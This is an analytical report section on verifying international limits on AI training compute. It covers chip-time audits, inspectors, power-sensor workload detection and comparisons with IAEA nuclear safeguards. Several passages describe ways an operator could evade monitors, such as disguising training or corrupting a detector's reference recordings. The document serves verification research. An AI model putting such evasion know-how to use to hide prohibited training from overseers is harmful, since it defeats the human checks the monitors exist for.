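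Inference also needs less communication between chips than training does. Racks of chips that serve users mostly send and receive text, while racks training a model together constantly exchange large updates to its weights. The AI Futures Project would therefore limit the connections between racks as well as rerun a sample of their work. This physical limit slows training without requiring the verifier to trust the chips or see the operator's secrets. It is uncertain how much the limit slows training, because researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, as Barnett noted of distributed training.

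Lui objects to devoting most of the technical and political effort to inference-only verification, though she sees some use in it and doesn't want researchers to work only on training verification. She acknowledges that training verification is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue, while inference-only verification supports a complete pause.

A complete pause would stop a lot of harmless work. Even the MIRI draft allows exceptions for some of it, and someone would have to check the training runs made under those exceptions. Plan A also eventually depends on training verification, because it has companies in several countries developing more capable models slowly and under supervision. If researchers have not worked out how to verify training by then, the parties will have to extend the pause or allow training they cannot verify.

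The boundary between inference and training is not always clear. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at tasks are inference, but they are used to improve a model. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to record whether each inference job's output feeds into training. A verifier who confirmed only that an approved model had produced the output would not know whether it was used for training.

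Developing inference verification first seems right if the parties need a pause soon, but Lui's warning is also sound, since any delay in developing training verification could prolong the pause. Neither kind of verification is ready yet. The UN Scientific Advisory Board was optimistic in June 2025, when it listed the division of computing between training and inference among the things verifiers could check "today or in the near future". *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools cannot yet be deployed. If a treaty to pause training were signed today, the parties would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would then allow them to turn the data centers back on.

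### Accounting for all chip time

Attestation is evidence of work that a chip did, but a rival accused of secret training has to show that its chips were not used for it. It can do this only by showing what they did instead. If the rival proves what a chip did for 700 of the 720 hours in a 30-day month, the verifier still knows nothing about the other 20.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides an auditor's work in the same way. The auditor must check that the computing capacity it can see went to the uses the company claims, and that the company is not using any other capacity. Lifland, a member of the AI Futures Project, wants AI companies to begin regular disclosures of this kind now, as a step towards slowing AI development.

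In the disclosure Dean and Larsen describe, a company would log every hour of chip time, along with the type of work, the person or account responsible, the kind of chip, and usually the model or data. About every two weeks, it would publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them. In their example, 64 percent of capacity goes to research that makes AI more capable, 19 percent goes to serving customers, and 7 percent is idle. The idle share includes spare chips, breakdowns, and new racks not yet in use.

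Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a company determined to get around their basic method could do so. With additional measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even against such a company. That may be accurate enough for slowing a company's research, where the aim is to cut a large share of its computing, but not for ruling out a single prohibited run. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.3×10²⁷ operations in a year, and 6 percent of that is almost 8×10²⁵. This is far above the limits of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP in the stricter proposals, though well below the limit of 10²⁷ in the others.

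To rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at this site over a year, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.2 percent of the chip time. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure is 99.92 percent. A country with ten such sites could split a run among them, so the unexplained share of chip time at each site would have to be ten times smaller.

Small jobs need records too, because without a matching record, Shavit notes, a verifier cannot tell whether a snapshot came from a brief experiment or from part of a huge training run. AI chips also do unrelated work, such as climate modelling, and he found no straightforward way to distinguish it from training. He therefore expects that some chips would have to be exempt at first, and the verifier could draw conclusions only about the rest.

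Idle chips pose a different problem because there is no computation for a verifier to rerun or a cryptographic proof to cover. The operator's log may be the only evidence that they were idle, unless the verifier has an independent source such as power sensors.

Even a complete log covers only the chips the verifier knows about, from the day the records begin. Attestation can therefore show that a declared run was as described. To show that there was no other run, the verifier also needs a full list of the rival's chips and an explanation for all the time they could have been working.

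## Inspectors and power sensors inside data centers

If a rival lets inspectors into its declared data centers, they can check the chips in person and install instruments that don't rely on data from the chips themselves. For example, a power sensor might confirm that chips the operator logged as idle did no work. This depends on the rival's cooperation and gives foreigners a close view of some of the country's most valuable and secret machines.

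### What inspectors would do

Scher and Thiergart describe a simple version in which international inspectors visit each data center, count the chips and set up security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips don't leave. This requires no new technology, so the parties could begin immediately.

The inspectors would also have to examine some of the chips, because a count can include replicas like those in the Super Micro smuggling case. As with the segments of a training record, a random sample of 300 chips would very probably expose the replicas if they made up 1 percent of the total.

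Cameras and seals monitor the servers between inspectors' visits. Cameras record anyone carrying servers out, and a broken seal is a sign that someone has opened a cabinet, but neither shows what the chips are computing. Both also have to work for months in a building that the suspected cheater controls. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to develop.

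Surprise visits are more likely to catch a long training run than a short one. Suppose inspectors arrive without warning, once a week on average, and always recognise a prohibited run. They would have a 98 percent chance of catching a run that takes 10,000 H100s 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but only about a one in three chance if 100,000 H100s did it in three days. The real chances would be lower, because a chip that is training looks like one that is answering questions. Under a low compute limit, inspectors at large sites would therefore have to stay permanently or leave sensors running.

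Inspectors and power sensors could most easily confirm that chips are switched off. A building that has shut down its chips might still draw 100 kilowatts for lighting and other purposes, but that is only enough to run about 70 H100s. A trusted meter on every supply line would therefore rule out nearly all chip use, provided the inspectors had found every line.

Idle chips are harder to check because they still have power and can start work at once. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that an idle Nvidia A100 chip drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on how recently it had been busy. A building full of idle chips would therefore draw substantial power, and the amount would change for innocent reasons.

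### Using access in place of unfinished technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often replace verification technology that isn't ready. An inspector standing next to a chip, for example, doesn't need the secret key that a remote location check depends on. They conclude that states could probably verify many AI agreements even if verification had to start very soon, although most of the mechanisms in their review would take years to develop.

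This works well for locating the chips, but it is harder to use for checking what they are computing. For that, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips, as the AI Futures Project does. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only enough outside bandwidth for text. Inspectors could install and check such limits with small changes to existing technology.

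Inspections would require many people at many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, so inspectors may have to cover fairly small data centers. The 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted would fill about 4,000 sites of that size. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people, so 4,000 sites would need about 20,000. The 86 large sites in Epoch AI's survey, which hold 44 percent of the world's capacity, would need only 430. Because most chips are in large sites, the worldwide total would be well below 20,000, but small sites would account for most of it.

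Concentrating chips in fewer places would reduce the cost. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls already reduce the number of governments whose participation is crucial. They also assume that governments have strong political will, because many would resist this kind of access.

### What inspectors could learn

A host has good reasons to resist inspectors and sensors, because its data centers may hold the weights of its best models, the data and code behind them, and military or intelligence work. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff. A state has to reveal something to show that it is complying, but it may believe that doing so makes it less safe.

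Counting chips reveals the least, though it still gives the rival an exact figure for the site's capacity. Reading the operator's code reveals far more. Sensors that a verifier installs to check for training could also be used for spying. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers worked out a model's design from the magnetic field around a chip.

One remedy is to restrict what inspectors and their instruments can access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would limit verification to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips running for several months. It would also have both sides vet the sensors and restrict what the sensors can do. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centers away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors don't have to enter a military base to count chips.

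Another option is to have software examine the secret information and report only the result, as Shavit proposes for training records. An article in Lawfare suggests that the United States and China could verify a treaty this way. For example, one state might learn only whether the other's training run had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

Harack and colleagues propose building a mutually verified data center, which both states would inspect thoroughly before it handled anyone's secrets, so that they have a computer they both trust. They would also install simple verification hardware in every monitored data center. Nobody has built a mutually verified data center, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order".

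None of these remedies fully deals with military work. If the host can declare some rooms off limits, the verifier learns nothing about the chips inside, and a prohibited run could happen there. The parties could keep exempt groups of chips very small, or limit their connections as Scher and Thiergart suggest, which doesn't require anyone to see the work. But a military that wanted to train its own large models would find both conditions hard to accept.

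### Six layers of verification

Because each method has weaknesses, researchers want to combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, proposes six layers, each a set of methods that could verify compliance on its own if the parties implemented it fully. The proposal draws on published research and 18 interviews with experts.

| Layer | Rests on | How it would work | Main weakness |
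|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | The parties may not trust the manufacturer, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Attached devices | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and check it against the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
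| Analog sensors | Attached devices | Power meters and similar sensors help estimate the total computing done, and trusted computers rerun part of the declared work | Technical problems remain unsolved, and the analysis probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | People | Staff report violations through protected channels | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
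| Interviews | People | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Guilty staff may be able to lie undetected |
| National intelligence | People | Agencies use informants, cyber operations and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Inspectors would probably have to install the taps and sensors and make sure nobody tampered with them, although inspection isn't one of the six.

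The layers are much more useful if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the six has an even chance of catching a particular violation. If they fail independently, a cheater escapes all six only one time in 64. But if a single flaw can defeat all of them, the cheater escapes half the time, as often as with one layer.

Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", which seems fair, but some share weak points. Analyzing data from taps and sensors requires trusted computers, so a fault in those computers could undermine both layers. A government that frightens its scientists into silence weakens both whistleblower programs and interviews. Combining one layer that depends on chips, one on attached devices and one on people would therefore probably give more protection than three that all depend on people.

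The verification layers that rely on people are closest to ready. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to implement, and interviews and intelligence work have long precedents. They think these methods could provide some assurance with little preparation, though it is unclear how much assurance. They expect a state could evade the chip, tap and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. Some chips already have useful security features, but an H100 has no tamper-proof log of its activity, and whoever controls the machine can reset or falsify its counters.

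For network taps, someone has to work out how to confirm from the intercepted data that a cluster ran only the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* deals with an earlier step, which is to record what goes in and out of a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. Verifiers would still have to analyse the record. For sensors, researchers need to be able to predict how much power a given job should use. Baker and colleagues also call for funding, pilot programs and teams that try to defeat the tools. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. (Amodo provides test hardware for this kind of research.)

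### How long until such checks are possible

Harack and colleagues asked which agreements states could verify if they had to assume the worst. They made four assumptions:

- Developers can spread training over many data centers with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes.
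- Treaties may have to regulate even those secret uses in detail, so the checks must protect secrets.

On these assumptions, they judge that states cannot verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. States can already verify cooperative projects that pool AI resources, because the shared institutions that run them normally give members enough information. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years.

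Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about acting soon, mainly because they expect governments to allow more access. They assume that governments are worried enough to accept intrusive inspections, while Harack and colleagues look for checks that work when governments insist on protecting even their most sensitive activities. If a crisis made governments willing to open their data centers, Scher and Thiergart's inspections could start at once. Without a crisis, five years looks like the better estimate, and the work would have to begin well before anyone needed the results.

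In November 2026, a group of researchers from China and Western countries published a joint paper on the subject. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss how to turn broad aims into specific claims that someone can check, and divide the ways of checking them into three approaches:

- oversight-based verification
- proof-based verification
- infrastructure-based verification

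Inspections and interviews seem to belong under oversight, cryptographic proofs under proof, and taps and sensors under infrastructure. Shih and colleagues describe the approaches as complementary, which fits Baker and colleagues' case for combining layers. Shih and colleagues also want the two countries to develop verification tools in a way that both can trust. Each side would suspect hidden weaknesses in a sensor or tap that the other had designed alone. They give no finished plan, concluding that the tools vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies.

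### Recognising training from a chip's current

Of the attached devices, power sensors have had the most testing recently. They are attractive because inspectors can clamp one around a cable without having to trust the chip, its software or its manufacturer, and because training makes a chip draw current in a different pattern from inference.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that identifying a chip's work from measurements such as power use would probably be difficult against a determined state, but might be feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code. They described two methods. The verifier can collect examples of permitted and prohibited work, including the disguises it expects, and train software to tell them apart. Or it can use a signature check, which involves recording only the permitted work and treating anything that looks different as suspicious.

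Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took recordings while it ran 17 AI models. Their software distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Their main test caught only 48 to 88 percent of cases disguised in one particular way, but an additional test raised that to at least 98 percent. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings from the chips themselves. They reached 98.2 percent accuracy across nine chip models, but only 43 to 87 percent on their hardest disguised cases.

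Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the signature check, and found no earlier experiment that had used outside sensors for one. The permitted work consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The method works as follows:

1. A sensor clamped around the power cable of an H200 measures the current about 200,000 times a second.
2. Software cuts the recording into five-second windows and describes the pattern of current in each window with 25 numbers.
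3. From recordings of permitted work alone, the software learns what normal windows look like. It then gives every new window a score, which is higher the less normal the window looks.
4. Separate recordings of permitted work set the threshold. Kimpson put it at the level that 5 percent of those windows exceeded.
5. During monitoring, a new window begins every second, and an alarm starts when three out of five windows in a row exceed the threshold.

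Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current, including training disguised in five ways. The software had been given no examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained prohibited training, whether disguised or not. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, which lasted from about five seconds to four minutes. The median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds, and there was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

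These results are excellent, but the false alarm rate is less certain than it looks because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and generated answers for less than half an hour. There were no false alarms while it was generating answers, but so short a test is statistically consistent with as many as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be too many for a large data center. If 10,000 chips each had their own sensor, inspectors would face more than 1,100 false alarms an hour and would need some way to combine signals from many chips before deciding which to investigate.

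The detection rate also needs some caution because Kimpson didn't test the disguise that had caused the most trouble in the two earlier studies, and the simulated cheater didn't adapt to the detector, whereas a state would. The margin was thin in places. The threshold was 0.63, permitted windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and windows of training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The few permitted windows whose scores overlapped with those of undeclared work all came at the start of a recording.

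An alarm doesn't prove that anyone has trained a model, because the monitor responds to any work that doesn't match the declaration. It was in alarm almost the whole time the chip did ordinary scientific arithmetic that Kimpson hadn't declared. Inspectors would treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, because the operator might have made a mistake or had a good reason to run something unexpected.

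### When the reference recording is wrong

A signature check compares a chip's electrical current with a reference, which is a set of recordings of permitted work. The verifier has to make these recordings on the operator's chips, so the operator has a chance to interfere. Kimpson tested the check with an incomplete reference and with a corrupted one.

An incomplete reference leaves out some permitted work. When the reference omitted idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. The monitor was useless, but this "loud failure," as Kimpson calls it, was obvious, and the verifier could correct it by recording the missing work.

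A reference is corrupt if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording. The software has no other information about what training looks like, so it treats everything in the recording as permitted. Similarly, suppose a guard sets up a metal detector by having supposedly harmless visitors walk through and adjusting it until it stays quiet. If one of them is carrying a knife, the detector will afterwards stay quiet for people with knives as well as for ordinary visitors.

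The same happened in Kimpson's tests. When the recordings used to set the threshold included training, the threshold rose and later training fell below it. When the recordings used to learn normal patterns included training, later training looked normal. In some tests, it was enough for training to make up a few percent of the recording. Either way, the monitor missed hidden training and raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would have no sign that it was broken.

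Honest mistakes can have the same effect. In one test, Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings the monitor learned from but included it in those used to set the threshold. The idle windows looked abnormal and raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes, again with no false alarms.

The verifier can test a monitor by running known training on the chip and checking whether the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor that missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17 percent of the windows in such a test, so one trial would have revealed the failure. But testing with undisguised training isn't always enough. When the reference included a small amount of training, the monitor still caught more than 99 percent of undisguised training but missed one kind of disguised training completely. The verifier therefore needs test cases that resemble permitted work as closely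 as a cheater's training would.

Inspectors would also have to be present during the recording and be sure that the operator isn't training anything. To know what the chip is doing, they may have to examine the operator's code, which the sensors were supposed to make unnecessary. They would need this access only briefly, which is easier to arrange than permanent access, but they would need it again whenever the operator wanted to run something new. They should also record on several days. When Kimpson used a few minutes of recording from one day, the check wrongly flagged 29 percent of the windows from the same permitted work on other days.

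### From one chip to a whole data center

Kimpson tested one chip running a model with 168 million weights, while the leading models have many billions and run on thousands of chips. A company that serves many models to many customers would have far more kinds of permitted work to record as a reference. Nobody knows how large that reference would become, or whether training would still be easy to recognise among such varied work. Kimpson also did not test one sensor on several chips, which a practical system would probably have to use.

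In practice, verifiers will more likely be allowed to meter a rack of chips or a whole building's power supply. The signal there combines many jobs, and power supplies and batteries along the way may smooth it. The meter may also take only about ten readings a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for a feature that might still be detectable under these conditions. When many chips train a model together, they all compute and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

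The rhythm drifts as chips warm up or slow down, so the method uses a sonar technique for tracking a changing tone. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of unconcealed training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. A simple meter taking two readings a second was enough.

They then tried eight ways of hiding the training, and only one succeeded. It hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of the runs that used it. In small experiments, the operator also needed between 93 and 267 percent more computation to train a model equally well. If that held for large models, a run that takes 10,000 H100s 29 days would take between 56 and 106 days. The delay would give inspectors more time, but it is far less than the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want verification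 and enforcement to impose on a cheating state.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power readings and had no measurements from a real data center. They used a published model of training and their own model of inference, so the detection rates depend on how realistic those models are. The method finds only training in which the chips work in step, which gives power use a regular rhythm. Other jobs with a similar rhythm would cause false alarms, and training without that rhythm would need a different detector.

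A meter can also help limit how much hidden computing took place, whatever kind it was. Every operation uses energy, so in principle a verifier could subtract the energy for the declared work and see what is left:

total energy = energy for declared work + energy for hidden work + overhead

The meter measures only the total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham examined how much work could be hidden by uncertainty about the other terms, and measured the energy per operation on A100 chips. That energy varied about 25-fold, mostly because some number formats need much more than others, but it also varied twofold within a single format.

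In the worst case, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of everything the chip could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because a chip performs more operations per second in some formats than in others. A real operator might not reach this upper limit, but the researchers showed that at least 41 percent was possible. The limit fell to 5.9 percent under the strictest conditions they considered, which included a verifier who can rerun the declared work.

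That is close to the 6 percent error that Dean and Larsen expect from audited logs, and it leaves a similar gap. If H100s behaved like the A100s in the tests, combining a power meter with reruns could help enforce a yearly limit of 10²⁷ FLOP at a site with 100,000 H100s, but not the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the declared work really ran, which a power meter can't confirm.

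A meter on the building might therefore detect the rhythm of a training run even when its readings couldn't put a tight upper limit on the total amount of hidden computing. This hasn't been tested in practice, because all the measurements so far come from individual chips and the results for whole buildings come from simulation. A proper trial would need a working data center whose operator agreed to let one team hide training runs and another look for them.

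## What carries over from nuclear safeguards

Most proposals for checking on AI borrow from nuclear arms control, because states have little experience inspecting each other in other fields. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements in more than fifty years, but only two major ones in other areas of arms control since the Second World War.

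These agreements led to two different verification systems. International inspectors visit states that have promised never to build nuclear weapons, while the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) checked each other's arsenals.

### How the IAEA audits nuclear material

The international inspectors work for the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers must accept the agency's checks, which it calls safeguards. The IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium because getting enough of the right material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Researchers who want to verify AI agreements concentrate on chips for much the same reason. A safeguards check works as follows:

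1. The state declares its nuclear facilities, the design of each one, and the material it holds.
2. The operator records all material that enters or leaves.
3. Inspectors visit, sometimes on a schedule and sometimes at random. They count containers, weigh them, take samples, and compare the results with the records.
4. Before leaving, they seal stored material and leave cameras running. If the seals are intact and the cameras recorded nothing unusual, the inspectors can rely on their earlier measurements. They call this continuity of knowledge.

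The audit itself is a subtraction:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 550 left. If inspectors find 547, the missing 3 kilograms may be stuck in the pipes or may be a measurement error, or someone may have taken them. The IAEA designs its statistical tests so that measurement errors cause a false alarm no more than about 5 percent of the time.

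The agency has also published what its checks should be able to detect. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material with which a state might be able to make one bomb. The agency estimates how long the state would need to turn the material into bomb parts in the worst case, where the necessary plants already exist and the other components are ready. The detection goals in the table come from the 2001 edition of the glossary and apply where the agency has not ruled out undeclared material.

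| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

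(Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20 percent uranium-235.)

These goals are less strict than they look. A state that took plutonium metal could finish the bomb parts in ten days, while the agency aims to notice within a month. Baker reports that critics also consider the significant quantities too large, perhaps by a factor of two to eight. The agency also does not aim for certainty. In 2001 it planned its sampling to give a 90 percent chance of detection where it wanted a high probability, and a 20 percent chance where it accepted a low one.

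An AI agreement would need similar goals, but based on a compute threshold instead of the significant quantity, and on the time needed to reach that threshold instead of the time needed to make bomb parts. A site with 10,000 H100s would reach a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, which is also the IAEA's goal for plutonium. An AI inspectorate would need a different deadline for each size of site, though, whereas the IAEA can set one for each kind of material.

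### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Until the 1990s, inspectors mainly checked whether a state's declarations were correct. Their agreements covered all nuclear material in the country, but they had few ways to look for material the state had not declared. Iraq took advantage of this by running a secret weapons program in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting, and it came close to making a bomb. The program came to light only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War.

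Baker lists experts' explanations for this gap. The negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them. They also thought that most states could not build a complete nuclear fuel industry, that governments would refuse wider inspections, and that inspectors had no good way to search anyway. AI negotiators could easily make similar assumptions. For example, Koopmanschap and Barten's view that nobody could secretly build an advanced chip factory seems right today, but the negotiators' belief about nuclear fuel was also reasonable at first.

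In 1993 the IAEA began a program to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It could take some of the new measures under its existing powers, such as wiping surfaces for traces of nuclear material. The rest needed new powers, which it set out in the 1997 Model Additional Protocol, a template for agreements that individual states can sign. A state that signs must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It must also let inspectors visit almost any location, usually with 24 hours' notice.

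Signing is voluntary, so coverage is still incomplete. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements that year, and 137 of them also had an Additional Protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 states. For another 61 states with a protocol, it could reach that conclusion only for the material they had declared.

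Baker finds that even with the protocol, the IAEA gets its leads on secret sites mainly from national intelligence agencies and has no comparably thorough search process of its own. But the protocol lets inspectors follow up a lead. In Iran, they sampled three suspected sites and found particles of processed uranium at all of them, which the government struggled to explain.

Baker knows of no state that tried to take a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. No state has acquired nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though North Korea did so after withdrawing. However, inspectors working without the Additional Protocol missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. No state is known to have built a secret nuclear fuel plant while a protocol was in force, but that record is shorter and includes hardly any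 attempts.

### What inspectors have lost in Iran

Inspectors can use their rights only if the host lets them in. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and Iran has not allowed the IAEA back into the bombed sites since. A new war began in February 2026, and more strikes hit nuclear facilities. In June 2026, after Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending that war, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). But they had not resumed at the bombed sites by November 19. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

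The IAEA no longer knows where Iran's highly enriched uranium is. Its last estimate was 440.9 kilograms on June 13, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The agency had recorded the uranium as 60 percent enriched, so the stockpile would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of such material within a month, but inspectors have not been able to check Iran's stockpile for a year and a half.

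A declaration is of little use until somebody can check it. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

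The two sides disagree about who is to blame. Grossi says Iran is legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible confuses the victim with the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

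A similar gap would do more lasting damage to an AI agreement. If inspectors got back into Iran and found all 440.9 kilograms, they would know that none of it had gone into a bomb. But suppose a rival shut inspectors out of a data center with 100,000 H100s for a month, long enough for a training run of about 10²⁶ FLOP. When the inspectors returned, they could count every chip and still not know whether such a run had taken place.

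### Rules borrowed from arms control treaties

The easiest rule to borrow is the ban on interfering with satellites. In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union relied entirely on national technical means, such as satellites, because the Soviets feared that inspectors would spy. Scher notes that the treaties from SALT I to New START forbade each side to interfere with the other's monitoring. This ruled out jamming satellites or putting nets over mobile missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, recalled that the ban was one of the first and easiest points to settle. Some treaties also required each side to display certain weapons, for example by opening a roof so that satellites could see inside.

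In an AI agreement, such a rule would protect the satellites and make deliberate concealment a violation in itself. But it suits missiles better than chips, because a state has to test missiles in the open. Chips run indoors, and an ordinary roof does not count as deliberate concealment.

On-site inspections came later, with the INF Treaty of 1987, START I in 1991 and New START in 2010. Each side told the other where its missiles and bombers were, then sent inspectors to count and measure a sample of the other's. The treaties allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year, all at declared sites. Each side still relied on satellites and spies to find hidden weapons.

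These inspections are a good precedent for managed access. The host escorted the inspectors and could check their equipment. Under New START, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. At three missile factories, about 30 foreign monitors lived nearby and checked whatever left the site, without entering the plant. This arrangement would work less well at a chip factory, because the monitors needed to examine only objects big enough to contain a banned missile, while a person can carry AI chips out in a bag.

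The Chemical Weapons Convention has the broadest right of access. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher proposes a similar right for AI, but points out that no state has ever used the Convention's. The right may still deter cheating, but nobody knows whether a powerful state would admit inspectors, or whether they would arrive in time to find anything.

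The US and Russia suspended their mutual inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. New START expired in February 2026, leaving no agreed limit on the two countries' strategic weapons for the first time in decades, according to *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026). In late September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed at a summit in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but this agreement does not restore inspections.

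### Nuclear practices that partly work for chips

| Nuclear practice | Equivalent for chips | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring facilities and material | Declaring data centers and their chips | A true list of chips does not reveal what they computed |
| Balancing stocks against shipments | Counting chips and comparing with sales records | The count stays correct if the operator misuses chips without moving them |
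| Seals and cameras | Seals on servers, cameras at the exits | Sealed plutonium lies idle, but sealed chips go on working |
| Watching suppliers | Tracking chips from the factory | Millions of chips left the factory before tracking began |
| Short-notice access | Inspecting suspected data centers | The operator can stop a job before inspectors arrive |

Chips are easier to verify than nuclear material in some ways. Inspectors can count chips exactly, but plutonium is often a powder or liquid that they have to measure. In a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 0.1 percent is 8 kilograms, or one significant quantity. Baker adds that advanced chips come from far fewer suppliers than uranium and the equipment to process it do.

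The main weakness in most rows of the table is that chips can be used to train a dangerous model without leaving their declared site. Building a bomb usually requires moving nuclear material out of its declared place, so a system that detects removal detects most cheating at declared sites. Baker finds no nuclear precedent for checking what software a machine has run.

### What nuclear inspectors have and AI inspectors lack

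Nuclear work leaves physical traces. Centrifuges scatter tiny particles of enriched uranium, and an inspector may pick some up by wiping surfaces with a cloth long after the work has ended. A running data center gives off heat, but after a training run ends, nothing on the chips or walls shows that it took place.

The IAEA's significant quantities also hardly change. They are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions of its glossary, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics. But the compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling, perhaps tenfold a year. If the significant quantity of plutonium fell that fast, it would go from 8 kilograms to 8 grams in three years, and the IAEA would have to keep redesigning its whole system.

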